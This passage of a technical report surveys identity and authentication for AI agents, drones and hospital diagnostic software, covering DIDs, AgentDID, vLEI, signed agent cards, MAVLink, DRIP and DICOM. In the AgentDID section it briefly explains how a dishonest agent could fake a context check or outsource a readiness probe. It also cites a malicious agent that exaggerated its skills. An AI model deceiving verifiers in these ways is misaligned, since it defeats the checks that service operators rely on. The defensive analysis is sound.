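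The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardized both DIDs and verifiable credentials, but their use for agents is newer. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the company Indicio issues credentials to agents, and in March 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation received a specification that extends the approach to the Model Context Protocol.

### The zero-trust framework of May 2025

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, propose a complete access system based on DIDs and credentials. An agent's identity would include its owner, its permitted tools, its intended tasks and a hash of its model. The framework has four layers:

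| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | Creates DIDs, and issues and stores credentials |
| Discovery and trust | Lets agents search a directory, the Agent Naming Service, for others with a given ability |
| Access control | Decides each request from the agent's credentials, the resource and the circumstances |
| Session management | Keeps a shared record of active sessions, so that one instruction can end an agent's sessions everywhere |

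In one example, a coordinating agent searches the directory for an agent that can analyse financial risk and holds a credential for compliance with US accounting rules. The directory returns a signed answer with the decentralised identifier (DID) of a suitable agent. That agent must then present its credentials again before it can read any sales figures. In another example, a temporary agent receives a credential that is valid for 15 minutes and covers a single job on one copy of a tool.

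The framework offers several degrees of revocation. If a personnel agent has a fault in the function that changes permissions, the issuer can revoke the credential for that function and leave the agent able to read staff profiles. If someone steals the agent's keys, its owner can deactivate the whole DID. During an attack, the session layer marks all the agent's sessions as ended, and software in front of each service refuses the agent's requests.

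Huang and colleagues published a demonstration software kit but report no measurements, even of revocation time and authorization delay, which they list among the criteria for judging the framework. Their claim of "instantaneous" session shutdown is therefore so far unsupported by data.

The session layer is also the hardest part to use between organisations. Every company would have to install the enforcement software and consult the same record. A single company can require this of its own departments, but the trading firm and the data company would need someone to run the record for both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a consortium could run it on a shared ledger. The members would then not need a single operator, but they would all still have to agree on who may disconnect an agent.

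### AgentDID, April 2026

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built and timed a narrower system. The agent's owner creates two key pairs, one for changing the DID document and one that the agent uses for everyday signatures. Someone who steals the everyday key can impersonate the agent but cannot lock out its owner.

Before issuing a credential, an issuer asks the owner to confirm their relationship to the agent, tries each of the agent's declared tools and records the agent's score on a standard test. It also checks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text that anyone can detect but only the holder of a private key can produce. The verifier then follows nearly the same exchange as the data company, but the published procedure checks only whether the credential has expired, not whether it has been revoked.

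AgentDID adds two tests of the agent's current state. In the readiness probe, the agent summarises a text it has not seen before, looks up the date and computes a hash of the text, all before a deadline. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results.

The researchers registered 100 DIDs on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and then ran up to 50 pairs of agents at once:

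| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering one DID | 15.4 seconds, at an estimated $0.88 |
| Average size of a credential | 1.23 kilobytes |
| Authentication | About 6.5 seconds |
| Readiness probe | About as long as authentication |
| Context check | Under 1 second |
| Complete exchange | About 13.5 seconds, with 1 pair or 50 |
| Completed exchanges with 50 pairs | 3.25 per second |

Blockchain lookups took up most of the authentication time. A delay of 13.5 seconds is acceptable when the data company first meets the research agent, but not before every request. After one successful exchange, the company could issue a short-lived token with proof of possession. The registration fee is also a reason to give blockchain DIDs to configurations rather than instances. Each registration costs $0.88, so the trading firm would pay about $88,000 a year for its 100,000 instance identifiers but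 less than $3 for its three configurations.

Xu and colleagues aimed to manage the identities of millions of agents. The delay stayed steady up to 50 pairs, which is encouraging but does not show at what scale the system would begin to slow down.

The paper also gives a proof that an attacker has a negligible chance of faking an agent's identity or state. The proof assumes honest issuers, secure signatures and a secure watermark, but the paper reports no test of the watermark. The identity claim follows from these assumptions, but the state claim is weaker. A dishonest agent can keep a clean copy of the conversation, hash that copy and sign the result with its own key, even if its model is working from something else. The hashes then match without any forged signature. The context check is therefore useful against accidental memory loss but not against deception. An agent could also pass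 the readiness probe by forwarding the task to a more capable agent.

### Company identifiers

The data company could rely on an authority that many businesses already use instead of choosing among unfamiliar issuers. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code for a company or other legal entity. Kech, the chief executive of GLEIF, which oversees the LEI system, writes in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026) that regulatory reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions already uses the code. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed digital credential based on it. The IETF draft *AGTP-LEI* (2026) describes the chain of trust, in which GLEIF accredits issuers, which then issue credentials to companies. Further credentials identify the people authorized to act for a company.

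GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential to the end of this chain. In its example, a chief financial officer authorizes an agent to exchange currencies up to a fixed amount for a limited period. The agent sends a payment provider its instruction and the credentials of the company, the officer and the agent. The provider verifies all three credentials, checks that none has been revoked and compares the payment with the limit. As with delegated tokens, somebody still has to enforce the limit on total payments.

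GLEIF would benefit from wider use of its identifiers, but it has good reason to start with the company, because a company usually outlasts changes to an agent's model, prompt and tools.

The company credentials exist, and in June 2026 Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reported a test of using them to open business accounts across borders. The agent credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined its fields, payment providers have no standard way to check it, and it is unclear whether an agent could pass its mandate to another agent. Kech describes a related hackathon prototype that lets a customer confirm during a call that a voice agent belongs to the company it names.

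### Agent cards and signed web requests

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents from different developers work together. Each agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file with the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements. Version 1.0 lets the operator sign the card. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the verifier puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't affect the result, then checks the signature with a key from a web address given in the signature.

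Signing is optional, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the verifier still needs rules about which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked. The rules should also cover which addresses the verifier can fetch keys from. If the data company fetched keys from any address, an impostor could sign a false card and direct the company to the matching key.

A valid signature also does not confirm that the card's contents are true. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent exaggerated its skills and attracted all the available tasks. Its publisher could have signed that card correctly, and the signature would have helped only afterwards, by showing whom to block. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (February 2026) would add selective disclosure to agent cards, which addresses privacy but not exaggeration.

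Web Bot Auth is a simpler method that lets websites recognise automated visitors. An operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website, and its agents sign their requests using HTTP Message Signatures. The data company fetches the key and confirms that the request came from whoever controls that domain. If the research agent ran on an AI company's service, the signature might identify the AI company rather than the trading firm. An IETF working group took up the method in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests that year.

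### Shopping agents and card networks

Card networks already have contracts with banks and merchants, so they can vouch for an agent without creating a new circle of trust. GLEIF reports that Visa launched its programme for shopping agents in April 2025 and, in October, a protocol for merchants to recognise them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, also launched in 2025, gives agents special payment tokens. Both networks have been handling agents' purchases in production since December 2025.

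Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on proving the customer's consent. A signed mandate records that the customer either confirmed a particular purchase or set rules under which the agent may buy on its own. The merchant can keep the mandate in case of a dispute.

Concordium's *Visa, Mastercard and Experian Built Agent Trust at the Payment Layer* argues that an identity tied to a payment network is hard to use elsewhere. Concordium offers a competing system, but the limitation is real, because the maintainer of a free software project has no payment to check and so can't rely on a card network as a museum selling tickets can.

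| Method | Root of trust | Who vouches for what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIDs and credentials | Issuers the verifier accepts | An issuer, for each claim it signs | Standards finished; early products and prototypes for agents |
| vLEI | GLEIF | Accredited issuers, for companies; an officer would vouch for the agent's authority | Company credentials available; agent credential proposed |
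| Signed agent card | Signers the verifier accepts | The publisher, for its own description | Optional part of A2A 1.0 |
| Web Bot Auth | Domain names | The operator, for its own requests | In use; IETF work began in 2025 |
| Card-network schemes | The card network | The network, for agents it has admitted and their payments | In production |

For the research agent's purchase, the data company could use Web Bot Auth to recognise the firm's domain, and take payment by card to avoid giving credit. It would need something like the vLEI only for a larger contract, when it has to know whom to sue.

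### Trusted issuers, gatekeepers and tracking

Anyone can create a thousand DIDs. They would cost about $880 on a blockchain, by Xu and colleagues' estimate, and almost nothing if hosted on the owner's website. A service that accepted any valid DID would be as exposed to fake accounts as one that accepted any email address. Credentials help only if the issuer makes them hard to collect, for example by giving each registered company only one credential for a free trial.

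Decentralized systems therefore still need trusted issuers. Huang and colleagues expect these to be mainly government agencies and large technology companies, and AgentDID's verifiers keep lists of the issuers they accept. DIDs make the verifier less dependent on an issuer during each check. The data company can verify a credential while the association's login service is offline. The firm can also change associations without renaming its agent.

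Maintaining those lists would take 200,000 evaluations if 1,000 data companies each evaluated 200 issuers. A shared list would need only 200, but whoever ran it could shut an agent out of the whole market. A student's home-built agent might never get a credential because nobody earns money by checking it. Huang and colleagues also warn that credentials for good behaviour might be available only to certain types of agent. A government that runs a compulsory registry, as some do for drones, can set grounds for refusal and appeal by law. A private list needs published rules to offer comparable protection. Services should remain free to accept issuers that are not on the list, and they can let unidentified agents do harmless things, such as reading prices.

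A permanent DID carries the tracking risk Flanagan describes, and an entry on a public blockchain may be impossible to delete. AgentDID's state tests also reveal information about an agent's workload and tools. Xu and colleagues plan to study privacy next.

SpruceID supports pairwise identifiers, which differ from one service to the next. If an issuer allows each agent only one identifier per service, the data company can still recognise an agent it has blocked. The trading firm also has reason to want pairwise identifiers, because data companies could otherwise compare its research agent's purchases and work out which shipping lines the firm was investigating before it bought any shares.

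## Identifying drones in flight

Someone who sees a drone over a school playground can't send it a fresh number and wait for a signed reply, as the data company can with the research agent. Small drones broadcast their identity over one-way radio, the observer's phone may have no internet connection, and the drone may be gone in two minutes.

An observer is one of three parties to whom a drone has to identify itself, and each needs different evidence:

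| Receiver | What the receiver needs to establish | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ground controller | The message comes from the operator's own fleet, and nobody has altered it | Message signing with a shared key, in use but optional |
| Public observer, such as a police officer | A registered drone sent the broadcast, and it is the one overhead | Signed broadcasts, standardized but not yet required |
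| Another drone | A position report is recent and comes from an authorized aircraft | Group keys or certificates, with a common standard still in draft |

### The control link

Many small drones exchange commands and position reports with their ground stations in a message format called MAVLink. Version 2 can add a signature to each message. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, one system, often the ground station, creates a 32-byte secret key and gives it to the drone over a secure connection such as a USB cable. The sender then computes

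$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of } H(k \,\|\, m \,\|\, \ell \,\|\, t)$$

where $k$ is the key, $m$ the message, $\ell$ the number of the radio link, $t$ the time and $H$ a hash function. There is no private and public key here. The receiver computes the same value with its own copy of $k$ and compares the two.

Cutting the hash to 48 bits saves radio capacity and still leaves guessing impractical. A random guess has a 1 in $2^{48}$ chance of succeeding, so an attacker sending 1,000 forged messages a second would need about 8,900 years on average. The choice of key matters more, because MAVLink allows operators to derive it from a typed phrase, and a short, common phrase is far easier to guess than 32 random bytes.

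Each message's timestamp prevents replay. A receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the last one on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. This works only if the clock is roughly right. According to *MAVLink Message Signing*, in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the time saved on board usually dates from the day somebody installed the key. After a restart, the drone could accept a command recorded weeks earlier, until it gets the time from GPS or a newer signed message. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute, which would close most of this gap.

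A shared MAVLink key, like a key shared by trading instances, identifies only the group that holds it. If an operator uses one key for 60 drones and their ground station, any of the 61 holders can send a message with drone 41's number and a valid signature. Giving each drone its own key solves most of the problem. However, the standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link, so an operator whose drones share a radio link would have to extend them. The ground station would also still hold a copy of each drone's key, so an accident investigator could not prove from a log of signed messages whether drone 41 or the ground station produced a given message.

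Many drones may not sign their messages at all. PX4 leaves signing off by default, and turning it on has no effect until someone also installs a key. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory published in March 2026, warned that anyone with access to a PX4 drone's MAVLink interface could run commands on it without cryptographic authentication. The advisory lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the public record of the weakness, credits Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation with reporting it and refers users to the signing instructions. It recorded no known exploitation at the time.

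### What Remote ID broadcasts

People often compare Remote ID to a number plate. The US rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in January 2021, requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, the time, their position, altitude and speed, the position of the control station or take-off point, and any emergency. The European Union's rules require similar information and add the operator's registration number. Phones can receive these broadcasts over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi.

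Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024) point out in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* that neither the US rule nor the technical standard behind the messages addresses whether the messages can be trusted. A sender can claim anything the message format allows, and an observer has no standard way to tell whether a broadcast comes from the drone overhead, a different drone, or a laptop in a parked car.

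Remote ID is still useful against careless pilots, since someone who strays over a playground by mistake has no reason to falsify the broadcast. It is much weaker evidence against someone who wants to hide or shift the blame to another operator.

### An identifier made from a key

The IETF developed the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) to add signatures to Remote ID. Its identifier is a 128-bit number that the drone's software computes from a public key. Leaving out a fixed constant, the formula in Moskowitz, Card and colleagues, in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft System Remote ID (UAS RID)*, is

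$$\text{identifier} = p \,\|\, g \,\|\, s \,\|\, H_{64}(p \,\|\, g \,\|\, s \,\|\, K)$$

Here $p$ is a 28-bit prefix that marks the number as a drone identifier, $g$ is 28 bits naming the registry, $s$ is 8 bits naming the algorithms, $K$ is the public key, and $H_{64}$ is a 64-bit hash.

An impostor can copy drone 41's identifier, but to sign under it, they would need a different key with the same 64-bit hash. Finding one would take about 585 years on average at a billion keys a second. Moskowitz and colleagues think 64 bits may be the shortest acceptable hash length. Even a matching key would be of little use, because the registry signs the drone's full public key, not only the hash.

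The registry's signed statement is called an endorsement. An international body endorses a national aviation authority's key, the authority endorses a registry company's key, and the company endorses drone 41's key. Each endorsement contains both parties' identifiers, the endorsed party's public key, and the endorsement's start and end dates.

The drone broadcasts all three endorsements during the flight, so an observer needs no internet connection. The observer's phone then checks the drone in four steps:

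1. It verifies the endorsements, starting from an authority's key already stored on the phone. This establishes that drone 41's key is registered, but anyone could have recorded and rebroadcast the endorsements.
2. It uses the drone's public key to verify the signature on a recent position report.
3. It checks that the report is still valid. Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest a period of about two minutes.
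4. The observer compares the reported position with the drone in the sky.

The last step replaces the fresh number that a verifier would normally send. Nobody can predict a drone's exact position and speed long in advance, but a person standing below can check them roughly by eye. If a laptop replays drone 41's reports while a different drone hovers over the playground, the reported position will not match that of the drone overhead.

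The comparison does not rule out an accomplice. Wiethuechter and colleagues acknowledge that the drone overhead might only be working with the key's holder or being watched by them. A registered transmitter on the ground could follow an unregistered drone and sign accurate reports of its position. DRIP would at least show whose registered key signed the reports, which would give the police a lead.

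### Fitting signatures into a Bluetooth broadcast

Older Bluetooth carries only 25 bytes in each radio frame, and a signature alone takes 64. A single endorsement fills seven frames. The phone cannot request a lost frame again, so the drone adds an eighth frame from which the phone can reconstruct any one of the others. If each frame independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the extra frame raises the chance of receiving a complete endorsement from 70% to 94%.

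Signing every message separately would take up too much radio time. Instead, the drone can send a manifest, which is a signed list of hashes of up to 11 earlier messages. The phone hashes the messages it has received and checks whether those hashes are in the list. In Wiethuechter and colleagues' example, the messages and one endorsement need 16 frames a second. Repeating the messages in signed form raises the total to 36, and the drone's signature still doesn't cover the endorsement. Sending a manifest instead raises the total to only 25, and the signature covers both the messages and the endorsement.

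Authentication is harder in short encounters because the standard requires the two higher endorsements only every five minutes. It requires a signed report at least every five seconds and the drone's own endorsement at least every minute. Suppose drone 41 flies at 15 metres a second and a phone can receive it for two kilometres, or 133 seconds. The drone would send at least 26 signed reports in that time. But if the phone had not encountered this registry before, and the drone sent at the minimum rate, the chance of receiving the registry's endorsement would be only 44%. Police forces could avoid the problem by loading the keys of all national registries onto their phones beforehand. In October 2026, Sangam Das circulated a draft on the IETF's drone mailing list about authentication during short contacts.

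Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest that an app show a drone in green when all its messages verify and in orange when some verify and others fail. Even if drone 41's operator is honest, somebody nearby could turn its mark orange by broadcasting messages with invalid signatures under its identifier. An orange mark is therefore a reason to keep watching the drone, but it doesn't prove that the operator is cheating.

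### Registries and the state of the rules

An observer with an internet connection can look up the drone's identifier in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that browsers use to find websites. Wiethuechter and Reid published the design in December 2025 in *DRIP Entity Tags (DETs) in the Domain Name System*. Public entries contain keys and endorsements, while the operator's personal details stay in a private registry. National authorities would decide who runs the registries and on what terms.

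Wiethuechter and Reid also describe registering a new identifier before each flight and deleting it afterwards. This would prevent strangers from linking one flight to the next, much as pairwise identifiers do for online agents. But it may not work for large numbers of aircraft, because each device would probably need its own credentials for updating the registry.

The technical work on DRIP is finished, but no regulator has accepted it yet. IETF's *Drone Remote ID Protocol (drip)* records that the working group has closed after six years and five published documents. Slides from an IETF meeting explain that each region still has to approve DRIP as a means of compliance, a method that satisfies the legal requirement. Several aviation authorities had privately shown interest. In April 2026, Robert Moskowitz wrote on the IETF's mailing list that he was working with the FAA on standard aircraft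 certificates for use with both DRIP and ADS-B, the system by which crewed aircraft broadcast their positions.

The US is also rewriting its rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the existing regulations, Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver for such flights (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general framework, Part 108, which includes cybersecurity requirements, a 400-foot ceiling and take-off from access-controlled sites (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, but its text was not yet public that month (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part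 108 Rule*).

The proposal would make authentication more important by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. If right of way depends on broadcasts, a false one could force a drone to leave its route. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way provision in January, and that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the planning for communication and collision avoidance.

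### Drones that identify each other

Drones flying in a group need to exchange positions several times a second, and they may have no connection to the ground. The simplest way to authenticate these messages is with a group key, which every drone holds. This needs little computing power but has the same weakness as a shared key on the control link. Anyone who extracts the key from one captured drone can impersonate all the others.

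Giving every pair of drones its own key avoids this, but 60 drones would need $60 \times 59 / 2 = 1{,}770$ keys. Certificates or DRIP endorsements scale better, because each aircraft needs only one key pair and the issuer's public key. However, verifying signatures takes processing time. If each drone signs five position reports a second, every drone has to verify 295 signatures a second from the other 59. At an assumed one millisecond each, that takes about 30% of one processor core, which may be a lot for a small aircraft that also has to process camera images.

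A mixed design is more practical. The drones authenticate each other with certificates when they meet, then agree on a group key for the frequent position reports. If somebody captures one drone, the other 59 use their individual keys to get a new group key that the captured drone cannot read. A compromised drone can still report false positions while it belongs to the group, so the others should check its reports against their own camera or radar data.

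DRIP has no finished standard for this yet. IETF's *Drone Remote ID Protocol (drip)* lists an individual draft from April 2026 on broadcasts and sessions between aircraft and other parties, but the working group closed without adopting it.

### Physical counterparts of a fingerprint

Small physical differences between drones can help to identify individual drones. Researchers have looked for these differences in chips, radio signals and movement.

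A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. When some memory chips power on, for example, their cells settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern specific to each chip. A drone with such a chip can rebuild its secret key from the pattern each time it starts, so it does not have to store the key on a memory card.

A few cells settle differently each time, and more do so when the chip is much colder or hotter than on the day of enrolment. As with the face readings in BIND, redundant data can repair a limited number of errors. For illustration, if 4% of the bits in a 256-bit pattern changed at room temperature and 15% in severe cold, the software would have to repair about 10 errors in the depot but 38 on a winter flight. If it could repair only 30, the genuine drone would usually fail to rebuild its key after a restart in the cold. Patterns from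 two different chips should differ in about 128 bits, so the designer can allow for more errors without accepting the wrong chip. But repairing more errors takes more redundant data, which reveals more about the pattern, so the chip needs more memory cells to keep the key secret.

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by its small imperfections, such as a frequency slightly above or below the intended one. At 2.4 gigahertz, two radios that differ by two parts per million are 4.8 kilohertz apart. Flying towards the receiver at 15 metres a second shifts drone 41's frequency by only 0.12 kilohertz, but temperature can shift it more. If the crystal that sets the frequency drifts by five parts per million between a warm depot and cold air, the signal moves by 12 kilohertz, and drone 41 could look like a different aircraft. Distance also weakens the signal, so noise and reflections from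 buildings hide small imperfections. Software therefore has to combine several features and learn them under many conditions.

*AI-Assisted Authentication* (Zhu and Al-Qaraghuli, 2022) describes earlier work in which a neural network recognised low-power devices from their raw radio signals. For drones, Wiethuechter and colleagues note that such equipment can detect replayed Remote ID messages but is not readily available and can be prohibitively expensive, especially for a person with a smartphone. An airport could justify the cost more easily than a school.

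Recognition from flight dynamics compares how a drone responds to wind and commands with how it responded before. A bent propeller or worn motor changes how a drone moves, but so does its cargo. A six-kilogram drone needs a third more thrust to hover when it carries a two-kilogram parcel, and two new aircraft of the same model probably differ by much less than that. New weather has a similar effect, and software trained on calm days may mistake the effect of an ordinary gust for a sign that the drone has been swapped. In older work that Zhu and Al-Qaraghuli survey, Karimibiuki and colleagues used machine learning to distinguish a device's autonomous behaviour from human operation and to block movements off the expected path. This could reveal that somebody had taken over the controls, but it could not identify the aircraft.

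| Method | What it can identify | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| PUF | A particular chip | Temperature, ageing, a new circuit board |
| Radio fingerprint | A particular transmitter | Temperature, distance, reflections, a new radio or receiver |
| Flight dynamics | An airframe together with its control software | Wind, cargo, repairs, software updates |

High accuracy on a few aircraft tested in one afternoon would be weak evidence for any of these methods. A convincing test would use many drones of the same model, collect the reference data and test data on different days, and include aircraft that were new to the software. The results would also have to include how often genuine drones failed authentication, since frequent checks in flight produce mostly false alarms, as they do with trading agents.

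A PUF is the most useful of the three for authentication because it produces a key that can sign a fresh message. The radio and flight measurements are better suited to raising an alarm, because neither gives a distant party evidence it can verify for itself.

### One flight of drone 41

Suppose an operator uses drone 41 to carry medicine from its depot to a rural clinic. At registration, a secure chip on the drone creates a key pair, and the registry endorses the public key after confirming who owns the aircraft. The operator installs a separate MAVLink key over USB, used only for this drone. The operator also keeps "drone 41" as the permanent name in its own records, because the DRIP identifier will change if the key pair does.

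Before take-off, the depot authenticates the drone and checks its software through measured boot. It then issues a credential valid for 45 minutes to cover the 40-minute route. An employee confirms that the control link rejects an unsigned command and that a phone shows the drone's Remote ID as verified.

The software check is necessary because neither the MAVLink key nor the DRIP key identifies the program that chooses the route. If somebody installs a different route planner, drone 41 can still send valid signatures. The Remote ID fields identify the aircraft or its operator and have no place for the planner's version. An investigator needs the depot's record of the check to find out which software flew the drone.

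Eighteen minutes into the flight, drone 41 loses its control link behind a hill, and nobody can send it a command or a revocation. It follows the plan its operator approved for this case, which could be to continue, turn back or land at a reserve site. It keeps broadcasting Remote ID messages, which people nearby can still verify offline.

Signing messages can make a drone harder to find. If a drone restarts in the air and loses the correct time, the ground station might reject its position reports as too old, even if they are accurate. MAVLink therefore allows a station to display position reports with bad signatures, preferably with an icon that marks them as untrusted. This exception is reasonable for finding an aircraft, but it does not justify letting a drone accept badly signed commands.

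If someone steals drone 41 after it lands at the reserve site and before the operator's van arrives, they can read its MAVLink key, because PX4 stores the key on a removable memory card that anyone holding it can read. Since drone 41 has its own key, the operator only has to cancel that one. If the whole fleet shared a key, employees would have to connect a cable to each of the other 59 drones to replace it, which would take almost ten hours at ten minutes per drone.

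The secure chip prevents the thief from copying the DRIP key, but anyone who can switch on the drone may still be able to use the key, so the registry should remove the drone's entry at once. Moskowitz and colleagues advise treating an identifier as fraudulent, revoked or expired if observers can neither look it up nor validate it. Observers without a connection will keep accepting drone 41 until its endorsement expires, so the registry should issue short-lived endorsements.

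Police return the drone a week later. The operator inspects it, reinstalls the software, and replaces the circuit board in case someone has tampered with it. The new board needs a new key pair, and therefore a new DRIP identifier. Moskowitz and colleagues say that identifiers should not be transferred to another aircraft or even to replacement electronics. The operator links the new identifier to "drone 41" in its records and closes the old entry. It also installs a new MAVLink key. According to one version of the PX4 documentation, this can be done only over USB. Another version, *MAVLink Message Signing*, says the drone also accepts a new key over other links if the message is signed with the current key, but rejects any key change while it is armed, meaning ready to fly. Technicians should check which version applies to their aircraft.

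### What should fail safe in the air

A web service can refuse a request it cannot authenticate, and usually nobody gets hurt. A drone whose motors stop at 100 metres hits the ground at up to 160 kilometres an hour. An operator should therefore treat the authority to carry out a mission separately from the functions that keep the aircraft safe:

| Event | What should stop | What should continue |
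|---|---|---|
| The control link goes silent | New destinations | The approved lost-link plan |
| Commands fail the signature check | Acting on those commands | Flight control and position reports |
| The credential expires in the air | New deliveries | Safe landing and Remote ID |
| The operator revokes the mission | The rest of the route | Flight to a suitable landing site |

PX4 always accepts unsigned collision warnings and unsigned traffic reports from crewed aircraft, because they may come from systems that cannot sign. This is a sensible default, since ignoring a genuine warning could cause a crash, but a false warning could make the drone swerve. If there is time, the flight software should check a warning against the drone's own sensors. Otherwise, it should make the smallest manoeuvre that avoids the reported danger. An unsigned warning should never be able to change the drone's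 destination.

Revocation is hardest when a thief has the control key and is already sending valid commands. Blocking the key on the ground has no effect on a drone that still accepts it. The operator could prepare for this by giving the drone a second public key that authorizes only a landing at an approved site, and by keeping the matching private key away from the ordinary ground station. The second key could also be stolen, but it would only let the thief force landings, not steer the aircraft into a crowd.

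The people and machines at the landing site should follow the same rule. If a headwind stretches drone 41's flight to 47 minutes, its credential expires two minutes before it arrives. An automatic landing pad that refuses every expired credential would leave the drone circling on a nearly empty battery. The pad should let it land, lock the parcel compartment, and request a new check from the depot before the next take-off.

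## Identifying diagnostic AI in hospitals

The X-ray classifier should be easier to authenticate than a drone. It runs on a server in the hospital, so the archive can challenge it at any time, and radiologists can still read scans if the archive rejects it. In practice the checks are often weaker, because much hospital equipment identifies itself only by name.

### One chest X-ray, from scanner to patient record

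Suppose a radiographer takes a chest X-ray at 2:31 in the morning. The image travels by DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that defines a file format and a network protocol for medical images.

| Step | Who has to be identified | Basic check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner sends the image to the archive | Scanner | DICOM node name | TLS certificate |
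| The classifier fetches the image | Classifier | DICOM node name | TLS certificate |
| The classifier writes its score to the patient record | Classifier | Sender's name in the message | Signed assertion |
| The radiologist signs the report | Radiologist | Password | Multi-factor login |

A node name (an "application entity title" in DICOM) is a label of up to 16 characters, such as `CXR_AI_1`. The classifier sends its own name and the archive's when it connects, and the archive may check them against a list. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that these names exist for routing and compatibility. The names cross the network unencrypted, and any program can use one. If a visitor's laptop on the hospital network connects as `CXR_AI_1`, the archive cannot distinguish it from the classifier by name.

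The opening exchange can also carry a username and password or a login ticket, but *Message Exchange*, part of the DICOM (2026) standard, makes this optional. The standard's current profile for encrypted connections requires servers to support mutual TLS but only encourages clients to do so, and a hospital may configure its server not to use it. A hospital can therefore buy two conforming products and still have an archive that never authenticates the classifier.

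If the hospital turns on mutual TLS, the archive should also check that the certificate belongs to the node name. Otherwise the infusion-pump server, with its own valid hospital certificate, could connect as `CXR_AI_1`. TLS also doesn't show the classifier where a stored image came from, because the classifier connects only to the archive. DICOM defines digital signatures for images, so if the scanner signed each image, the classifier could check the signature hours later.

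### What internet scans found

*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an internet scan from October 2025 that found 9,141 DICOM endpoints. Only 4.6% of DICOM hosts supported TLS. The researchers connected under arbitrary node names, and 1,780 services gave them access to patient data. Of the 3,777 connections that failed, 3,355 failed because the server did not recognise the node name the researchers had used for it. But 170 directory servers running beside DICOM services gave out node names to anyone who asked.

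Yaben and colleagues scanned in January 2026 and excluded 2,625 hosts, 39% of the apparent total, because they looked like decoys or faulty responders. Of the 4,021 that remained, 3,979 accepted an unencrypted connection without credentials. The researchers did not request any patient data, so the 3,979 figure is not a count of leaks. Brüggemann and colleagues did not filter out decoys, and 13 operators told them that the system they had found was a decoy, so the study's totals are probably too high.

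Both studies cover internet-accessible imaging services in general, not AI classifiers. They provide little evidence about how many hospitals check certificates on their internal networks, but they show that many operators rely on the network perimeter for security and have left gaps in it. Four weeks after Brüggemann and colleagues warned operators, the number of exposed DICOM hosts had fallen by only 1.6%.

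Hospitals have a legitimate reason for not using encryption internally. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired certificate can cut communication between medical devices, with unpredictable consequences for patients. Automatic renewal, as in SPIRE, reduces this risk, but old scanners may not support it.

### A signed assertion for the patient record

Newer record systems use FHIR, a web-based standard from the organisation HL7. HL7's *Backend Services* describes how a program acting on its own gets access, using OAuth's client-credentials flow. The hospital registers the classifier's public key in advance, decides what it may do and gives it a client identifier. When the classifier wants to write the score, it signs a short statement, whose fields HL7's *Client Authentication* defines:

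```json
{
  "iss": "cxr-classifier",
  "sub": "cxr-classifier",
  "aud": "https://records.hospital.example/token",
  "exp": 1796438160,
  "jti": "a-random-value-never-used-before"
}
```

Both `iss` and `sub` contain the client identifier, because the classifier is both the issuer and the subject of the statement. The other fields limit where, when and how often anyone can use the statement, much as in a DPoP proof. The statement must expire within five minutes. After verifying it with the registered key, the server issues an access token that should also last no more than five minutes. The classifier could limit its request to the `system/Observation.c` scope, which lets it create results but not read or change existing ones.

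HL7 advises against refresh tokens here, so a classifier that works around the clock signs at least 288 statements a day. This is continuous authentication in the sense that the classifier keeps renewing a credential. However, the access token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy could use it to add false results.

HL7 strongly prefers that the software's supplier publish its public keys at a web address, so that the supplier can replace them without contacting every hospital. The hospital then also depends on the security of that address, because an intruder who controls it could add their own key.

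Few of the FHIR servers visible from the internet advertise this method. In Brüggemann and colleagues' scan, 41 of 506 servers mentioned SMART, the family of FHIR login methods that includes Backend Services. Some were probably test servers, and a server's description of itself can be incomplete.

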